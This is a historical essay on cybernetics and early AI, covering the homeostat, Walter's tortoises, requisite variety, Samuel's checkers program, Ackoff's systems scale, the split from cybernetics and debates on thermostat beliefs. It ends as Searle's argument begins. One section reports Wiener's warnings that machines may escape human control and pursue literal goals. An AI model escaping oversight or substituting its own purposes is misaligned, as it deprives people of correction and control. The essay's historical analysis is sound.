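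Ashby compared the homeostat with a rat in an experiment by the psychologist O. H. Mowrer. The rat stood on an electrified grille and jumped, squealed and bit the bars until it happened to press a pedal that stopped the shocks. The comparison works well for the first trial, but by about the tenth the rat usually went straight to the pedal, and the homeostat cannot improve in this way.

The most serious difficulty was time. Suppose that any setting has one chance in ten of suiting a given environment, and that the machine takes one second on average to find a setting that suits a single environment. A setting that suits N environments at once then takes

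t = 10^N ÷ 10 seconds

Three environments take 100 seconds, but twenty take 10^19 seconds, more than three billion centuries. Ashby concluded that people would wait forever for their adult abilities if, like homeostats, they depended on one lucky setting to supply them all.

Ashby's remedy was to divide the machine into parts that adapt more or less separately. If a different part handled each of the twenty environments, twenty successive searches would take about 20 seconds. Ashby thought most of the world divides up like this, since turning a page does not normally change the lighting or move the table. The remedy fails for problems that do not divide. The homeostat is therefore good evidence that a machine can repair its own feedback without a designer's help, but not that random search could produce anything like a brain.

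### Grey Walter's tortoises

William Grey Walter, a neurologist in Bristol, built machines that travelled around a room, whereas the homeostat sat on a bench and moved its magnets. He made the first two, Elmer and Elsie, between 1948 and 1949, according to Nautilus. *An Imitation of Life* (Walter, 1950) reported his experiments with them in Scientific American. People called the machines tortoises because of their shells. *W. Grey Walter and his Turtle Robots* records that Walter chose the name *Machina speculatrix* because the machine "explores its environment actively, persistently, systematically as most animals do".

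The machinery was simple. A tortoise had a light-sensitive tube for an eye, and two valve amplifiers worked relays that controlled a steering motor and a drive motor (*Grey Walter Tortoise, Elsie*). The eye turned with the front wheel. In the dark, the steering motor kept both turning, so the tortoise wandered while its eye swept the room. A moderate light stopped the steering, and the machine drove towards it. A very bright light started the steering again, so the machine veered away. If the shell hit something, it closed a contact that made the tortoise turn and move off at another angle.

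The tortoise's hutch contained a bright lamp and a battery charger. A freshly charged tortoise approached the hutch and turned away from the glare. As its battery ran down, only brighter light would repel the tortoise, and eventually it drove in and recharged. An observer could reasonably say that the tortoise had been exploring and was now hungry. The change followed from the state of the battery, so no part of the circuit chose between the two activities.

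Walter's most surprising report was of a tortoise flickering and jigging in front of a mirror. Each tortoise carried a small lamp that was lit while the steering motor ran. The lamp's reflection stopped the steering, which switched off the lamp, which started the steering again. Walter thought that if an animal did this, people might accept it as evidence of some self-awareness. The circuit explains the behaviour without self-awareness, and another tortoise's lamp could also set off a dance of turning and backing. This is awkward for the 1943 method, which judges a system from its behaviour alone. An observer could find the cause by trying mirrors, lamps and other tortoises in turn, but would have to know which experiments were worth doing.

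A writer in Time's *Science* section decided that the tortoises' ability to find light, find electricity and back away from obstacles was "quite enough intelligence for a simple, happy life". *Grey Walter Tortoise, Elsie* compares their "simple tropisms" to bacterial intelligence, with "intelligence" in quotation marks. Not all of Walter's fellow members of the Ratio Club, a dining club for British cyberneticians, were pleased by the publicity. *Grey Walter’s Anticipatory Tortoises* judges the machines hugely insightful but says they had little immediate influence, partly because the electronics of the time were too primitive for anyone to take the idea much further.

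### The law of requisite variety

Ashby's work on regulation also led to a theorem, published in 1956, that sets a limit on what any regulator can do, whether it is a thermostat or a person. He presented it as a game played on a table of outcomes. The disturbance determines the row, the regulator selects a column in response to that row, and the entry where they cross is the outcome. Ashby assumed that no outcome appears twice in the same column, so different disturbances lead to different outcomes if the regulator's response stays the same.

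A regulator with 3 possible responses to 12 possible disturbances must use at least one response for four or more disturbances. Different disturbances met with the same response are assumed to give different outcomes, so at least 12 ÷ 3 = 4 outcomes remain. Six responses could bring the number down to two, and the regulator needs 12 to have any chance of producing the same outcome every time.

Ashby called the number of possibilities their variety and usually measured it by its logarithm, which turns the division into a subtraction:

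variety of outcomes ≥ variety of disturbances − variety of responses

In bits, the example gives 3.58 − 1.58 = 2, or four outcomes. This is the law of requisite variety. Ashby's own phrase for it, according to the Cybernetics Society, was "only variety can destroy variety", though people usually quote it as "variety absorbs variety".

The minimum depends on the assumption that each outcome in a column follows from only one disturbance. Thick walls break this assumption, because they make many changes in the weather indistinguishable indoors before the heating does anything. If every outcome in a column could follow from two different disturbances, the minimum in the example would fall from four to two. Ashby allowed for this with an extra term in the formula.

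An on-off thermostat can satisfy Ashby's law of requisite variety, despite having only two responses to any number of draughts and open windows, because it responds repeatedly. Ashby imagined a water bath whose temperature needs correcting, up or down, 100 times a day for a year. That makes 36,500 two-way choices, which gives 2^36,500 possible sequences.

An autopilot illustrates the law. Gusts, shifting passengers and uneven engines disturb the aircraft, but a good autopilot keeps the flight so smooth that a passenger with the blind down cannot tell whether it is windy. For Ashby, a good regulator prevents information about the disturbances from reaching the thing it protects.

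No experiment could disprove Ashby's law, because it is a fact about how entries can be arranged in a table. For the same reason, it cannot be used to distinguish intelligent regulators from unintelligent ones. A machine with a printed list of 12 disturbances and 12 correct responses satisfies the law as well as a fencer who has to read an opponent's movements. The law does not explain how a regulator gets the right responses, although Ashby and Roger Conant later argued that a good regulator must be a model of what it regulates.

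### Amplifying intelligence

In the last pages of his 1956 book, Ashby turned from regulation to intelligence. He thought that people could amplify their power to choose much as a crane amplifies their physical power. A crane driver can lift a locomotive with a small movement of the hand because the crane draws on another source of energy.

Ashby returned to the water bath, whose owner could make all 36,500 corrections by hand, each requiring one bit of selection. The owner could instead build a thermostat, and Ashby supposed that selecting and assembling the right parts would take 1,000 bits. Those 1,000 bits would then produce 36,500 bits of correct selection, an amplification of about 36 times. The extra information comes from the water, whose temperature reaches the thermostat without passing through the owner.

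Ashby then argued that problem solving is largely, and perhaps entirely, a matter of selection. A child naming an object selects one word from all words, and a child working out how to find a ball in a field selects one of a few good paths. "Intellectual power" might therefore be "power of appropriate selection", in which case amplifying selection would amplify intelligence. As proof that selection could be amplified, he pointed to genes, which are too few to specify a brain in detail but build one that gets the rest of its organization from its surroundings. He said that if a talking black box kept giving correct answers to difficult problems, people could hardly deny that it showed the behavioural equivalent of high intelligence.

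Ashby's argument has a weak step between the water bath and the black box. The thermostat makes 36,500 correct choices, but they are all the same choice between heating and not heating. The water bath arithmetic counts choices without measuring their difficulty, so it supports the conclusion only if difficulty doesn't matter. In that case, the thermostat would have more intellectual power than most people use in a day. The genetic example is better, since a brain can solve problems that no gene specifies. It shows that a limited source can produce something more capable, but not how an engineer would do it.

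### Learning machines and literal goals

In 1952, Ashby asked whether a mechanical chess player could outplay its designer. By the end of the decade, a machine had done so at checkers. Arthur Samuel programmed it at IBM, and it could beat him after 10 to 20 hours of learning and play.

The machine scored each possible move by adding up weighted quantities, such as the number of pieces on each side and their freedom to move, and played the move with the highest total. With a weight of 3 for a piece and 1 for each available move, for example, capturing a piece but losing two available moves scores 3 − 2 = 1, so it looks worth doing. In the 1961 edition of *Cybernetics*, Wiener says that up to this point the machine follows a rigid program and is not a learning machine. But from time to time it stopped playing and reviewed its past games to find the weights that best separated wins from losses.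 If freedom of movement turned out to matter more and its weight rose to 2, the same capture would score 3 − 4 = −1 and the machine would pass it up.

Unlike the homeostat, Samuel's machine used its failures to decide what to change. But a person had supplied the list of quantities, and the machine was clumsy in the endgame because it used the same strategy throughout.

Wiener wrote in 1961 that the idea of machines that learn was as old as cybernetics, because the anti-aircraft predictor of the 1940s already depended on the statistics of past flights. Mathematicians had worked out how to use those statistics, but a computer could itself collect them and adjust the predictor. By 1961 feedback was so familiar to engineers that he worried his book might seem trite. The new learning machines could play games and perform "other purposive acts", and steadily improve at them.

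In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) rejected the belief that nothing can come out of a machine that people have not put into it. His example was a checkers-playing machine that had escaped its maker's effective control, at least in that game. He argued that a machine could escape control without being cleverer than people, because it might work too fast for them to understand it in time.

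People also control machines by feedback, so they need information as well as an off switch. The owner of a fast machine may be able to turn it off but not know when to. Wiener compared people in this position to patients with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand because they cannot feel the position of their limbs. In one of his examples, a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity bankrupts its owner, who discovers too late that production should have stopped six months earlier.

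Wiener warned that an automated factory would do exactly what it was programmed to do, even if the result was not what people wanted. He found the same pattern in old stories about magic. In "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death in a factory. Similarly, a machine trained on war games might win on points but fail to preserve the country if the rules of the game did not match the country's aims. Wiener concluded that if people cannot intervene once a machine has started, they must first make certain that "the purpose put into the machine" is the one they want and not just a vivid imitation of it.

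This warning applies even if the bottle factory does not learn, want anything or choose its own goal. Someone else gave it its purpose, as Hans Jonas would have insisted. Learning makes the danger worse because it changes the means the machine uses, so its owner may not foresee how it will reach the goal. Wiener also feared something closer to independence. He wrote that people want an intelligent slave to be obedient as well, but that "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". His examples support the original warning much better than this second fear, because none of them involves a machine that replaces the purpose it was given.

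### Ackoff's scale

In *Towards a System of Systems Concepts* (1971), the American management scientist Russell Ackoff drew up a scale of systems whose top division separates those that choose only their means from those that also choose their ends. He wanted to give students one set of terms for a field in which all the pioneers had used their own vocabulary.

He started with what brings about a change in a system:

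- A reaction is a change for which some other event is sufficient. When someone turns a switch, the light has to come on.
- A response is a change for which some other event is necessary but not sufficient. When it gets dark, a person may turn on the light, but the darkness does not settle the matter.
- An act is a change for which no event in the environment is either necessary or sufficient. The system's own internal changes bring it about. Much human behaviour is like this, and Ackoff thought that a computer could also act, because of its own program.

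He then graded systems by whether they choose their behaviour and whether they choose its outcome.

| Type of system | Behaviour | Outcome | Ackoff's examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-maintaining | Varies, but the triggering event determines it | Fixed | Heating with a thermostat; a compass |
| Goal-seeking | Varies, and the system chooses it | Fixed | An electronic maze-solving rat; systems with automatic pilots |
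| Multi-goal-seeking and purposive | Varies, and the system chooses it | Varies, but the initial event or state determines it | A computer programmed to play several games |
| Purposeful | Varies, and the system chooses it | Varies, and the system chooses it | Human beings |

Ackoff defined a purposive system as a multi-goal-seeking system whose goals have something in common. A computer programmed to play both noughts and crosses and checkers is purposive because its goal in each is to win, but an instruction from outside usually decides which game it plays. A purposeful system can change its goals while conditions stay the same, and so "displays will". Ackoff's highest class was a special kind of purposeful system, the ideal-seeking system, which pursues something it can approach without limit but never reach, as scientists do when they try to eliminate errors of observation. Whenever it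 attains one goal, it adopts another that is closer to the ideal.

Under the 1943 classification, every servomechanism was purposeful. On Ackoff's scale, a thermostat is at the bottom, alongside Taylor's compass needle, because it can only react and cannot improve with experience. The view that early feedback machines merely reacted is therefore closer to Ackoff's than to that of the founders of cybernetics.

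Ackoff placed automatic pilots one step higher, among goal-seeking systems, without giving a reason. A goal-seeking system must be able to respond differently to the same event, in an unchanging environment, until it produces a particular result. The homeostat fits this definition well, since it tries one setting after another until its magnets settle. Ashby's badly connected autopilot does not fit, because it repeats the same wrong action to the end. Ashby chose it as his contrast for that reason.

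Minorsky's equation suggests that only some autopilots qualify as goal-seeking. If the rudder angle depends only on the heading error and the rate of turn, the same readings always produce the same angle, and the machine reacts just as a thermostat does. With an integral term, the rudder angle also depends on past errors, so the same error produces different angles at different times. This is at least close to Ackoff's definition of goal-seeking. But a factory temperature controller with an integral term does the same, so the distinction would depend on the control law, not on whether the machine is a thermostat or an autopilot. Ackoff may have been thinking of a whole aircraft that can reach its destination in several ways, since he wrote of systems *with* automatic pilots.

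A deeper problem is that whether behaviour counts as "chosen" depends on which causes the observer includes. The electronic rat turns right when it hits a wall, goes the opposite way if that fails, and then goes back the way it came. It follows a fixed rule, and its position in the sequence determines what it does next, just as the accumulated error determines an autopilot's rudder angle. If "chosen" means only that the outside event does not determine the behaviour by itself, both machines choose. But Ackoff allowed the cause of a reaction to lie inside the system, so an observer who counts the rat's internal state among the causes will say that it reacts. For the same reason, the homeostat looked spontaneous or mechanical depending on whether the observer was watching its switches.

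The upper division is easier to apply to the machines of the period. Samuel's program could beat him, but it could not choose to lose or to play a different game, so it was not purposeful in Ackoff's sense. Systems engineers still use his terms, though they have moved this boundary. SEBoK's *Concepts of Systems Thinking*, part of an online guide to systems engineering, classes most machines and software as purposive but puts "sufficiently complex machines" with humans among the purposeful. Ackoff's test was whether a system selects its ends, and a machine can be extremely complex without doing that.

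## How artificial intelligence separated itself from cybernetics, 1955–1975

Artificial intelligence researchers had little to do with cyberneticians by 1971, when Ackoff put the thermostat at the bottom of his scale. Their field took its name from *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955), a funding proposal dated 31 August. It asked for ten people to spend two months at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire, starting from the conjecture that people can describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it.

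### The Dartmouth proposal

The 1955 Dartmouth proposal lists seven topics, none of which is feedback or control: programming computers, using language, networks of model neurons, measuring the difficulty of a calculation, self-improvement, forming abstractions, and the role of randomness in creative thought. The cyberneticians had written about signals, errors and goals, but McCarthy and his colleagues wrote about words, rules, concepts and programs. They speculated that people do much of their thinking by manipulating words according to rules for reasoning and guessing. They thought that people's inability to write good enough programs was a bigger obstacle than the speed of the machines.

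Artificial intelligence still had strong links to cybernetics when it began to separate from it. In 1955, "A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence" credited earlier work on neuron networks by Walter Pitts and Warren McCulloch, who had chaired the main American conferences on cybernetics. Among the four proposers, Marvin Minsky, then at Harvard, had built a machine that simulated learning in nerve networks, Nathaniel Rochester of IBM was simulating such networks on computers, and Claude Shannon had founded information theory.

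John McCarthy, a mathematician who had just arrived at Dartmouth, had the idea for the project. In *The Dartmouth Conference* (1987), he recalled that, besides the other proposers, he had known Oliver Selfridge, John von Neumann and Donald MacKay to be interested in intelligent machines. He did not name Wiener, but he later counted von Neumann and MacKay among those who, like Wiener, had taken a different approach from his own.

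The Rockefeller Foundation gave $7,500 for the Dartmouth workshop, half of what the proposers had asked for. Some invitees never came, and most of the others stayed only briefly, so there was no real joint work. The only results from working programs came from Arthur Samuel's checkers player and a program by Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and J. C. Shaw that proved theorems in logic. Mitchell, in *Symbols versus Cybernetics*, thinks the meeting still mattered because it distinguished the new field from its neighbours.

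### McCarthy's reasons for the name

The best-known evidence that AI's founders deliberately left cybernetics was written more than thirty years later. In *Review of The Question of Artificial Intelligence by Bloomfield*, McCarthy (1988) wrote that he had invented the term "artificial intelligence" partly "to escape association with 'cybernetics'", whose "concentration on analog feedback seemed misguided". In analog feedback, a voltage or position varies smoothly with the quantity it represents, as it did in Ashby's homeostat. McCarthy also wanted to avoid having either to accept Wiener as a guru or to argue with him. In his July 1988 draft, he added that some of AI's pioneers "carefully avoided" the word "cybernetics" to keep the distinction clear. A later version, *The Question of Artificial Intelligence*, omits that sentence but keeps the remark about Wiener.

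This is a recollection, and a year earlier McCarthy had given a different reason. He and Shannon had been collecting papers for a book, which they called *Automata Studies* because Shannon wanted a modest title. McCarthy found many of the papers pedestrian, so he decided to "nail the flag to the mast" when naming the summer project. The two accounts are compatible, since in 1988 he called cybernetics only one of several reasons. The 1955 proposal gives neither reason, so the documents show that the proposers left feedback out but not why.

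### Steady correction and search

McCarthy also thought the key to AI was programming computers rather than building special machines, and that none of von Neumann, Wiener, McCulloch, Ashby and MacKay had thought in those terms. Alan Turing had made the point about programming in 1950, but when McCarthy asked a panel of AI researchers in about 1979 who had read Turing's paper early on, nobody had.

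*Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, Minsky's January 1961 survey of the field, contains the clearest technical case against relying on feedback. Minsky starts from search. A machine that can check whether a proposed solution is right can in principle try every possibility, but in chess that means about 10^120 sequences of moves. A useful program must therefore avoid most of the search.

Feedback offers one way to search, which Minsky called hill-climbing. A machine has several dials and a meter that shows how well it is doing. It turns each dial slightly, notes the effect on the meter, moves all the dials in the direction that helped, and repeats. Minsky noted that engineers had studied many such systems under names like "self-optimizing" servomechanisms. The method scales well because doubling the number of dials only doubles the number of small tests. Unlike Ashby's homeostat, the machine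 also uses the result of each test to choose the direction of its next move. Minsky admired Ashby's discussion of search but thought ultrastability was little more than a machine's ability "to search until something stops it".

Hill-climbing can get stuck on a low peak, but Minsky thought finding any peak at all was a worse difficulty, because in hard problems a small change usually makes either no difference or an enormous one. He compared the landscape to a set of flat-topped mesas, where measured performance doesn't show which way to go.

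Minsky's example was a learning program by R. M. Friedberg that tried to write other programs, each 64 instructions long, for tasks as easy as combining two bits. Whenever one of these programs worked, Friedberg's system made each of its instructions more likely to appear again. The system took about 1,000 times as long as pure chance would have. Minsky explained that instructions work in groups, so rewarding them one by one gives credit in the wrong places. Steering a ship avoids this problem because half a degree of extra rudder has about half the effect of one degree, whereas a program with 63 correct instructions out of 64 may do nothing useful.

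Minsky's alternative was to plan. If each step of a problem offers ten choices and the solution takes twenty steps, a blind search may need 10^20 trials. Four intermediate goals would divide the problem into five searches of four steps each, which need only

5 × 10^4 = 50,000 trials

Ashby's remedy for the homeostat gave the same kind of saving, but it relied on a world that already divides into nearly separate parts. Minsky wanted the machine to analyse the problem and find the intermediate goals itself.

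Minsky also wrote in a footnote that he was "unconvinced" by MacKay's praise of analogue devices. The footnote is modest evidence from the period for McCarthy's later recollection, since it shows that at least one of the founders had doubts about analogue machinery by 1961. It is not a rejection of feedback. Minsky wrote that hill-climbing was always present in the background of far more complex systems, and doubted only that any single simple mechanism would be enough.

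### Means-ends analysis

Newell, Shaw and Simon's General Problem Solver, or GPS, was one of the most ambitious of the new programs. It compared the current state of a problem with the goal, looked up the difference in a table, and applied a method listed there for reducing it. Its designers called this means-ends analysis.

In an example that Minsky took from Newell, Shaw and Simon, the General Problem Solver (GPS) has to turn the logical expression "S and (if not P, then Q)" into "(Q or P) and S".

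| Current expression | Difference that GPS finds | Method from the table |
|---|---|---|
| S and (if not P, then Q) | S is on the wrong side | Swap the two sides of "and" |
| (if not P, then Q) and S | "If" appears where the goal has "or" | Replace "if not A, then B" with "A or B" |
| (P or Q) and S | P and Q are in the wrong order | Swap the two sides of "or" |
| (Q or P) and S | None | Stop |

The second replacement is valid because "if the bus didn't come, she walked" is true in the same cases as "the bus came or she walked".

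This procedure has the same basic structure as the Gyro-pilot's feedback loop. Minsky described the goal in almost the same terms as Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow had in 1943. He asked what a problem's goal could be except to "reduce the 'difference' between the present state and the desired state". He even kept their unfashionable word "teleological", arguing that nobody could easily solve a problem without thinking about purposes.

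The Gyro-pilot measured one kind of error, the number of degrees the ship was off course to port or starboard, and corrected it with one rule. The General Problem Solver (GPS) handled several kinds of difference, such as a wrong position or a wrong connective, each of which needed its own method. To find these differences, the program needed a description of both the current expression and the goal, including how their parts fitted together. Because it worked on symbols inside the computer, a program of this type could also try a step and discard it, whereas the Gyro-pilot's corrections physically turned the ship.

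These differences are important, but they do not separate response from intelligence. Minsky wrote that the choice of method, seen from outside, could be treated as a "stimulus-response" activity, because the program looked up its answer in a table. GPS also depended heavily on the table's contents. If the entries were too vague, reducing differences would do little to shorten the search. According to *Conjoined Twins*, a column on the history of computing in Communications of the ACM, Newell and Simon's techniques proved textbook theorems startlingly well but disappointed when GPS extended them to other problems.

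### Why the fields parted

*A Short History of Cybernetics in the United States* (Umpleby, 2008) dates the split to the 1956 Dartmouth conference, between people who wanted to study the brain and people who wanted to write programs. That date seems too early, because much of the conference proposal concerned neuron networks. *Cybernetics, Automata Studies, and the Dartmouth Conference on Artificial Intelligence* (Kline, 2011) draws on unpublished archives and finds complex relations among the three fields in the 1950s. *Conjoined Twins* dates the firm boundaries to the 1960s, when AI's leaders excluded topics and methods they had inherited from cybernetics. Citation patterns support the later date, since work on neural networks remained prominent into the early 1960s before symbolic work overtook it.

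The two groups also settled in different university departments. Newell later described a division between symbolic and "continuous" systems, with AI going to computer science and continuous systems to electrical engineering. Umpleby likewise says that Wiener's branch of cybernetics, which included thermostats and automated assembly lines, went into electrical engineering. A student could then learn to design autopilots without taking a course in AI.

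Funding helped AI grow. McCarthy gave much of the credit to the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider, who headed a new office at ARPA, the US defence research agency, and regarded AI as relevant to military command systems. Technology's Stories links ARPA's interest to the pioneers' promises of rapid progress and describes the agency's support over the next decade as unprecedented. The leading American centre for cybernetics, the Biological Computer Laboratory at the University of Illinois, lost government funding in the early 1970s. Umpleby attributes this to the Mansfield Amendment, which cut off money for research unrelated to a military mission. The amendment may help explain why cybernetics faded, but it came too late to explain AI's separation from the field.

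There was also hostility. The Open University's *Conclusion*, from a course on AI, quotes Seymour Papert admitting to "some hostility" behind the research for *Perceptrons*, the 1969 book in which he and Minsky attacked simple neural networks. He added, "Money was at stake." But that dispute was about networks that learn, so it is weak evidence of what either man thought of feedback control. Minsky had predicted in 1961 that brain-like networks with little built-in structure would "never threaten to compete" with deliberately designed programs, but neural networks now dominate AI.

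Other explanations concern cybernetics itself. *A Coming of (Information) Age Story*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology of a later book by Kline, reports his view that cybernetics suffered from being too many things at once, among them a field of study, a philosophy and a fad. Umpleby, a cybernetician, says that its practitioners never agreed on fundamentals and that university programmes usually closed when their founders retired. Malapi-Nelson (2015), in *Merging the Natural with the Artificial*, argues that historians have relied too much on outside causes such as funding. He thinks the theory undermined itself, because Ashby stretched the idea of a machine to cover learning and adaptation, and von Neumann found serious limits in the mechanical model of the brain. Even if he is right about the collapse, McCarthy and Minsky had a simpler reason to leave, since they wanted to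 write programs.

### The cyberneticians' objection

Cyberneticians thought AI had gone wrong in how it understood knowledge and intelligence. In *Cybernetics — A Definition*, written for a 1991 encyclopedia and later revised, Paul Pangaro argues that AI treats knowledge as a commodity that engineers can store in a machine, and considers the machine intelligent if it applies that knowledge to the world. Cyberneticians hold that intelligence is an attribute of an interaction. On this view, a chart of a harbour in a computer's memory would not be intelligence, however detailed it was, and an observer would have to look at how the ship, the crew and the water affected one another.

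Pangaro's charge fits expert systems, programs built around large collections of rules, better than it fits the work of 1961. GPS stored little knowledge, and Minsky did not define intelligence as stored knowledge. The cybernetic view that intelligence lies in interaction is also incomplete. A thermostat interacts with its room, so anyone who holds this view still has to say which interactions are intelligent. Pangaro granted that cybernetics, like AI at the time, had not solved the problem of machine intelligence. He thought the two groups wanted different results anyway, since AI researchers valued working examples and cyberneticians valued powerful descriptions.

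### Who called feedback unintelligent

The contrast between feedback that responds and AI that thinks is mostly a later description. Neither the Dartmouth proposal nor Minsky's survey claims that feedback machines merely respond and have no intelligence. Minsky came closest when he wrote that simple learning systems "cannot cope with any significant novelty" without some ability to classify new situations, but that is a claim about what such systems can do by themselves. Ackoff did write in 1971 that a thermostat can only react, but he was not an AI researcher. McCarthy's "misguided" dates from 1988 and was a judgement about where research should go. The Open University's author, who worked in AI in the mid-1980s, remembers colleagues dismissing cybernetics "with a shrug" as empty theory, and now considers that view arrogant and wrong.

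AI researchers prepared the way for the separation from cybernetics by choosing which tasks counted as AI. In 1949 the computing pioneer Edmund Berkeley had called any machine that handled information flexibly a mechanical brain, and his readers could build one from relays and two light bulbs. *Conjoined Twins* describes early AI as a retreat from this position. Herbert Simon believed that a computer was thinking when it proved a theorem but not when it processed a payroll or solved a differential equation numerically. AI came to mean work on tasks that existing methods could not yet do, so fewer tasks counted as AI whenever ordinary methods improved. Automatic steering never counted, since it had been on sale since 1922.

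Minsky acknowledged that such a boundary proves little. He thought "intelligence" meant performances that "we happen to respect, but do not understand", and he expected both people and machines to seem less mysterious once someone explained how they worked. By that standard, the Gyro-pilot may have seemed unintelligent partly because Minorsky had explained steering so well. McCarthy later argued that even a thermostat could have beliefs.

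## Whether a thermostat has beliefs, 1971–1999

McCarthy (1979), in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, chose the thermostat partly to provoke people who thought it was sloppy to talk of machines' beliefs. When the philosopher John Searle later asked what beliefs his thermostat had, McCarthy replied that it had three: that the room was too hot, that it was too cold, and that it was just right. Searle, in a passage quoted in Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024), told the story as his favourite exaggerated claim on behalf of computers. But McCarthy meant the answer seriously, and philosophers spent the next two decades arguing over what would make the bend in a thermostat's metal strip a belief about the room.

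### Legitimate and useful beliefs

McCarthy considered it legitimate to ascribe a belief to a machine if the ascription expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person. He considered it useful if it helps someone understand how the machine is built, explain or predict what it does, or repair it. He thought ascribing beliefs to a thermostat was legitimate but hardly useful, since anyone can understand a thermostat without doing so.

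McCarthy attributed to an ordinary on-off thermostat one goal, that the room should be OK, and three possible beliefs, that the room is too cold, too hot or OK. He attributed no other beliefs to it, such as beliefs about whether the heating is on or who won the battle of Waterloo.

Anyone can ascribe beliefs to anything, so McCarthy needed a way to reject bad ascriptions. He wrote B(s, p) to mean that a machine in state s believes the sentence p. He doubted that any one formula could define the right B for every machine, and instead gave criteria for judging a proposed B as a whole. The beliefs should be fairly consistent with one another, and new ones should come from observation or follow from old ones. The machine should mostly do what it believes will achieve its goals. The fewer beliefs it takes to account for the behaviour, the better. This last criterion rules out ascribing beliefs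 to stones, because beliefs would not help explain anything a stone does.

The thermostat meets these criteria, which do not include complexity. McCarthy noted that cars are more complex than thermostats but that it is hard to find any beliefs to ascribe to a car.

John McCarthy compared ascribing beliefs and goals to solving a cryptogram. A codebreaker cannot prove that a solution is the only one, but two different solutions almost never fit the same message unless it is very short. The comparison supports ascribing beliefs to people more strongly than to thermostats, because a thermostat with only three beliefs and one goal is like a very short message, which more than one solution might fit.

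McCarthy's best evidence that it is useful to ascribe beliefs to thermostats came from his own house. It was too hot upstairs, and he wondered whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed it was cold there, or the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed the water was too cold. Neither explanation was right. A stuck valve had prevented a controller from shutting off the hot water. Thinking about beliefs gave him a list of faults to check without a wiring diagram. But "the upstairs sensor is reading low" would have led him to check the same part, so this is only modest evidence that anyone needs the word "belief".

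### Why the easy cases belong

McCarthy (1983), in *The Little Minds of Thinking Machines*, defended ascribing beliefs even to machines that people already understand, a practice critics could fairly question. He compared leaving out such machines to starting the number system at two. Someone with nothing has nothing to count, and someone with one thing doesn't need to count it, but mathematicians found that the system works best with zero and one included. A thermostat lets people check an ascription of belief against a mechanism they fully understand. Ascribing beliefs becomes useful with machines that only experts understand, or that nobody does.

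McCarthy's *The Little Thoughts of Thinking Machines* (1983) takes an example from the instructions for an electric blanket, which warned customers that a control left on a radiator would "think" the entire room was hot and make the bed too cold. McCarthy thought the manufacturer could have left out the quotation marks around "think".

McCarthy also conceded that these machines differed greatly from more intelligent ones. The machines people had so far found useful rarely had beliefs about beliefs, which he thought a program would need to work out what it doesn't know and where to find it. His own heating system could not close the valve, but he saw no reason to say that it knew this, and it could neither report the failure nor work around it. He similarly argued that chess programs had beliefs about particular positions but almost none about chess in general, which he thought explained many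 of their weaknesses.

### Dennett's three stances

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett had come to a similar view by thinking about prediction. In *Intentional Systems* (1971), he imagined playing chess against a computer and trying to predict its next move. From the *physical stance*, the player would trace the electrical state of every part, which is possible in principle but hopeless in practice. From the *design stance*, the player would follow the program's instructions and assume that nothing breaks, but the best chess programs were already too complex for even their designers to predict this way. From the *intentional stance*, the player would work out the best move given the computer's goals and information, and expect the computer to make it. AI researchers later used a calculation to choose between describing a system by its design and describing it by its goals.

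In 1971 Dennett thought it made no difference whether people called the computer's information "beliefs" or "Intentional whatnots", since the predictions would be the same. He went further in *True Believers* (1981), where he held that any system is a believer in the fullest sense if attributing beliefs and desires to it predicts its behaviour reliably and in quantity.

If anything whose behaviour the intentional stance predicts has beliefs, then far too many things seem to have them. Dennett raised this objection himself, using the lectern in front of him as an example. The lectern might believe that it stands at the centre of the civilized world and want to stay there. The stance then predicts that it will not move, and it doesn't. Dennett answered that the stance adds no predictive power here, because everyone already knew what the lectern would do and chose its beliefs to fit.

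If belief depends on what an observer needs to predict a system, a thermostat seems to have none, since a heating engineer can predict it without mentioning beliefs. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined Martians who could predict people atom by atom, as easily as engineers predict thermostats. For these Martians, people would not be believers either. Dennett replied that the Martians would be missing something real. A stockbroker can order 500 shares of General Motors with countless different movements of the fingers and voice, all with much the same effect on the market, and only someone who thinks in terms of what the broker wants can see what these movements share. Observers can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but whether it works is an objective fact.

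The philosopher Jonathan Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* (1993), thought that this reply should have led Dennett to exclude thermostats. An animal may run, swim or climb after food, guided sometimes by a smell and sometimes by a sound. No single mechanism explains all these episodes, and only "it wants food and does what it thinks will get food" unites them. Bennett proposed a "unity condition", under which talk of beliefs is justified only where it unites behaviour that no single mechanism explains. A thermostat fails this condition because one link between temperature and switch explains everything it does.

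McCarthy partly answered Bennett's objection by pointing out that the three beliefs stay the same even though thermostats measure temperature in different ways. The beliefs therefore unite different models of thermostat, but Bennett's condition requires them to unite the behaviour of a single thermostat, so his objection still seems right about any individual one.

### More sensors and more ways to act

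Dennett called the thermostat a degenerate case and argued that it has no concept of a boiler or of heat. It would therefore be more accurate to say that it believes the A is too F than to grant it half a dozen beliefs, such as that the boiler is on. With a different sensor and output, the same control mechanism could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train, and nothing inside it would reflect the change.

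Dennett then imagined improving the thermostat by giving it an eye that can recognize shivering people, an ear so that someone can tell it how cold the room is, and enough geography to conclude that Winnipeg in December is probably cold. It also gets more tasks, such as choosing the fuel, buying it from the cheapest reliable dealer and checking the weather stripping. Each addition leaves fewer other jobs its mechanism could do. A mechanism that deals with fuel merchants and shivering people could not control a train, and if someone moved it to one, its sensors would detect the difference. Eventually only one interpretation of its internal states is practical, and Dennett would then say it has beliefs about heat and about this particular room.

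Dennett acknowledged in a note that this point repeats McCarthy's comparison with a cryptogram, which has fewer possible solutions the longer it is. Dennett saw "no magic moment" on the way from a simple thermostat to a person, but he thought the difference in degree was so great that knowing how a thermostat works inside gives very little insight into how a person does.

### Searle's objection

*Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980) is best known for the Chinese room thought experiment. Someone who knows no Chinese sits in a room and uses an English rulebook to match Chinese symbols to other Chinese symbols. The resulting answers are as good as a native speaker's, but the person understands none of them. Searle concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding.

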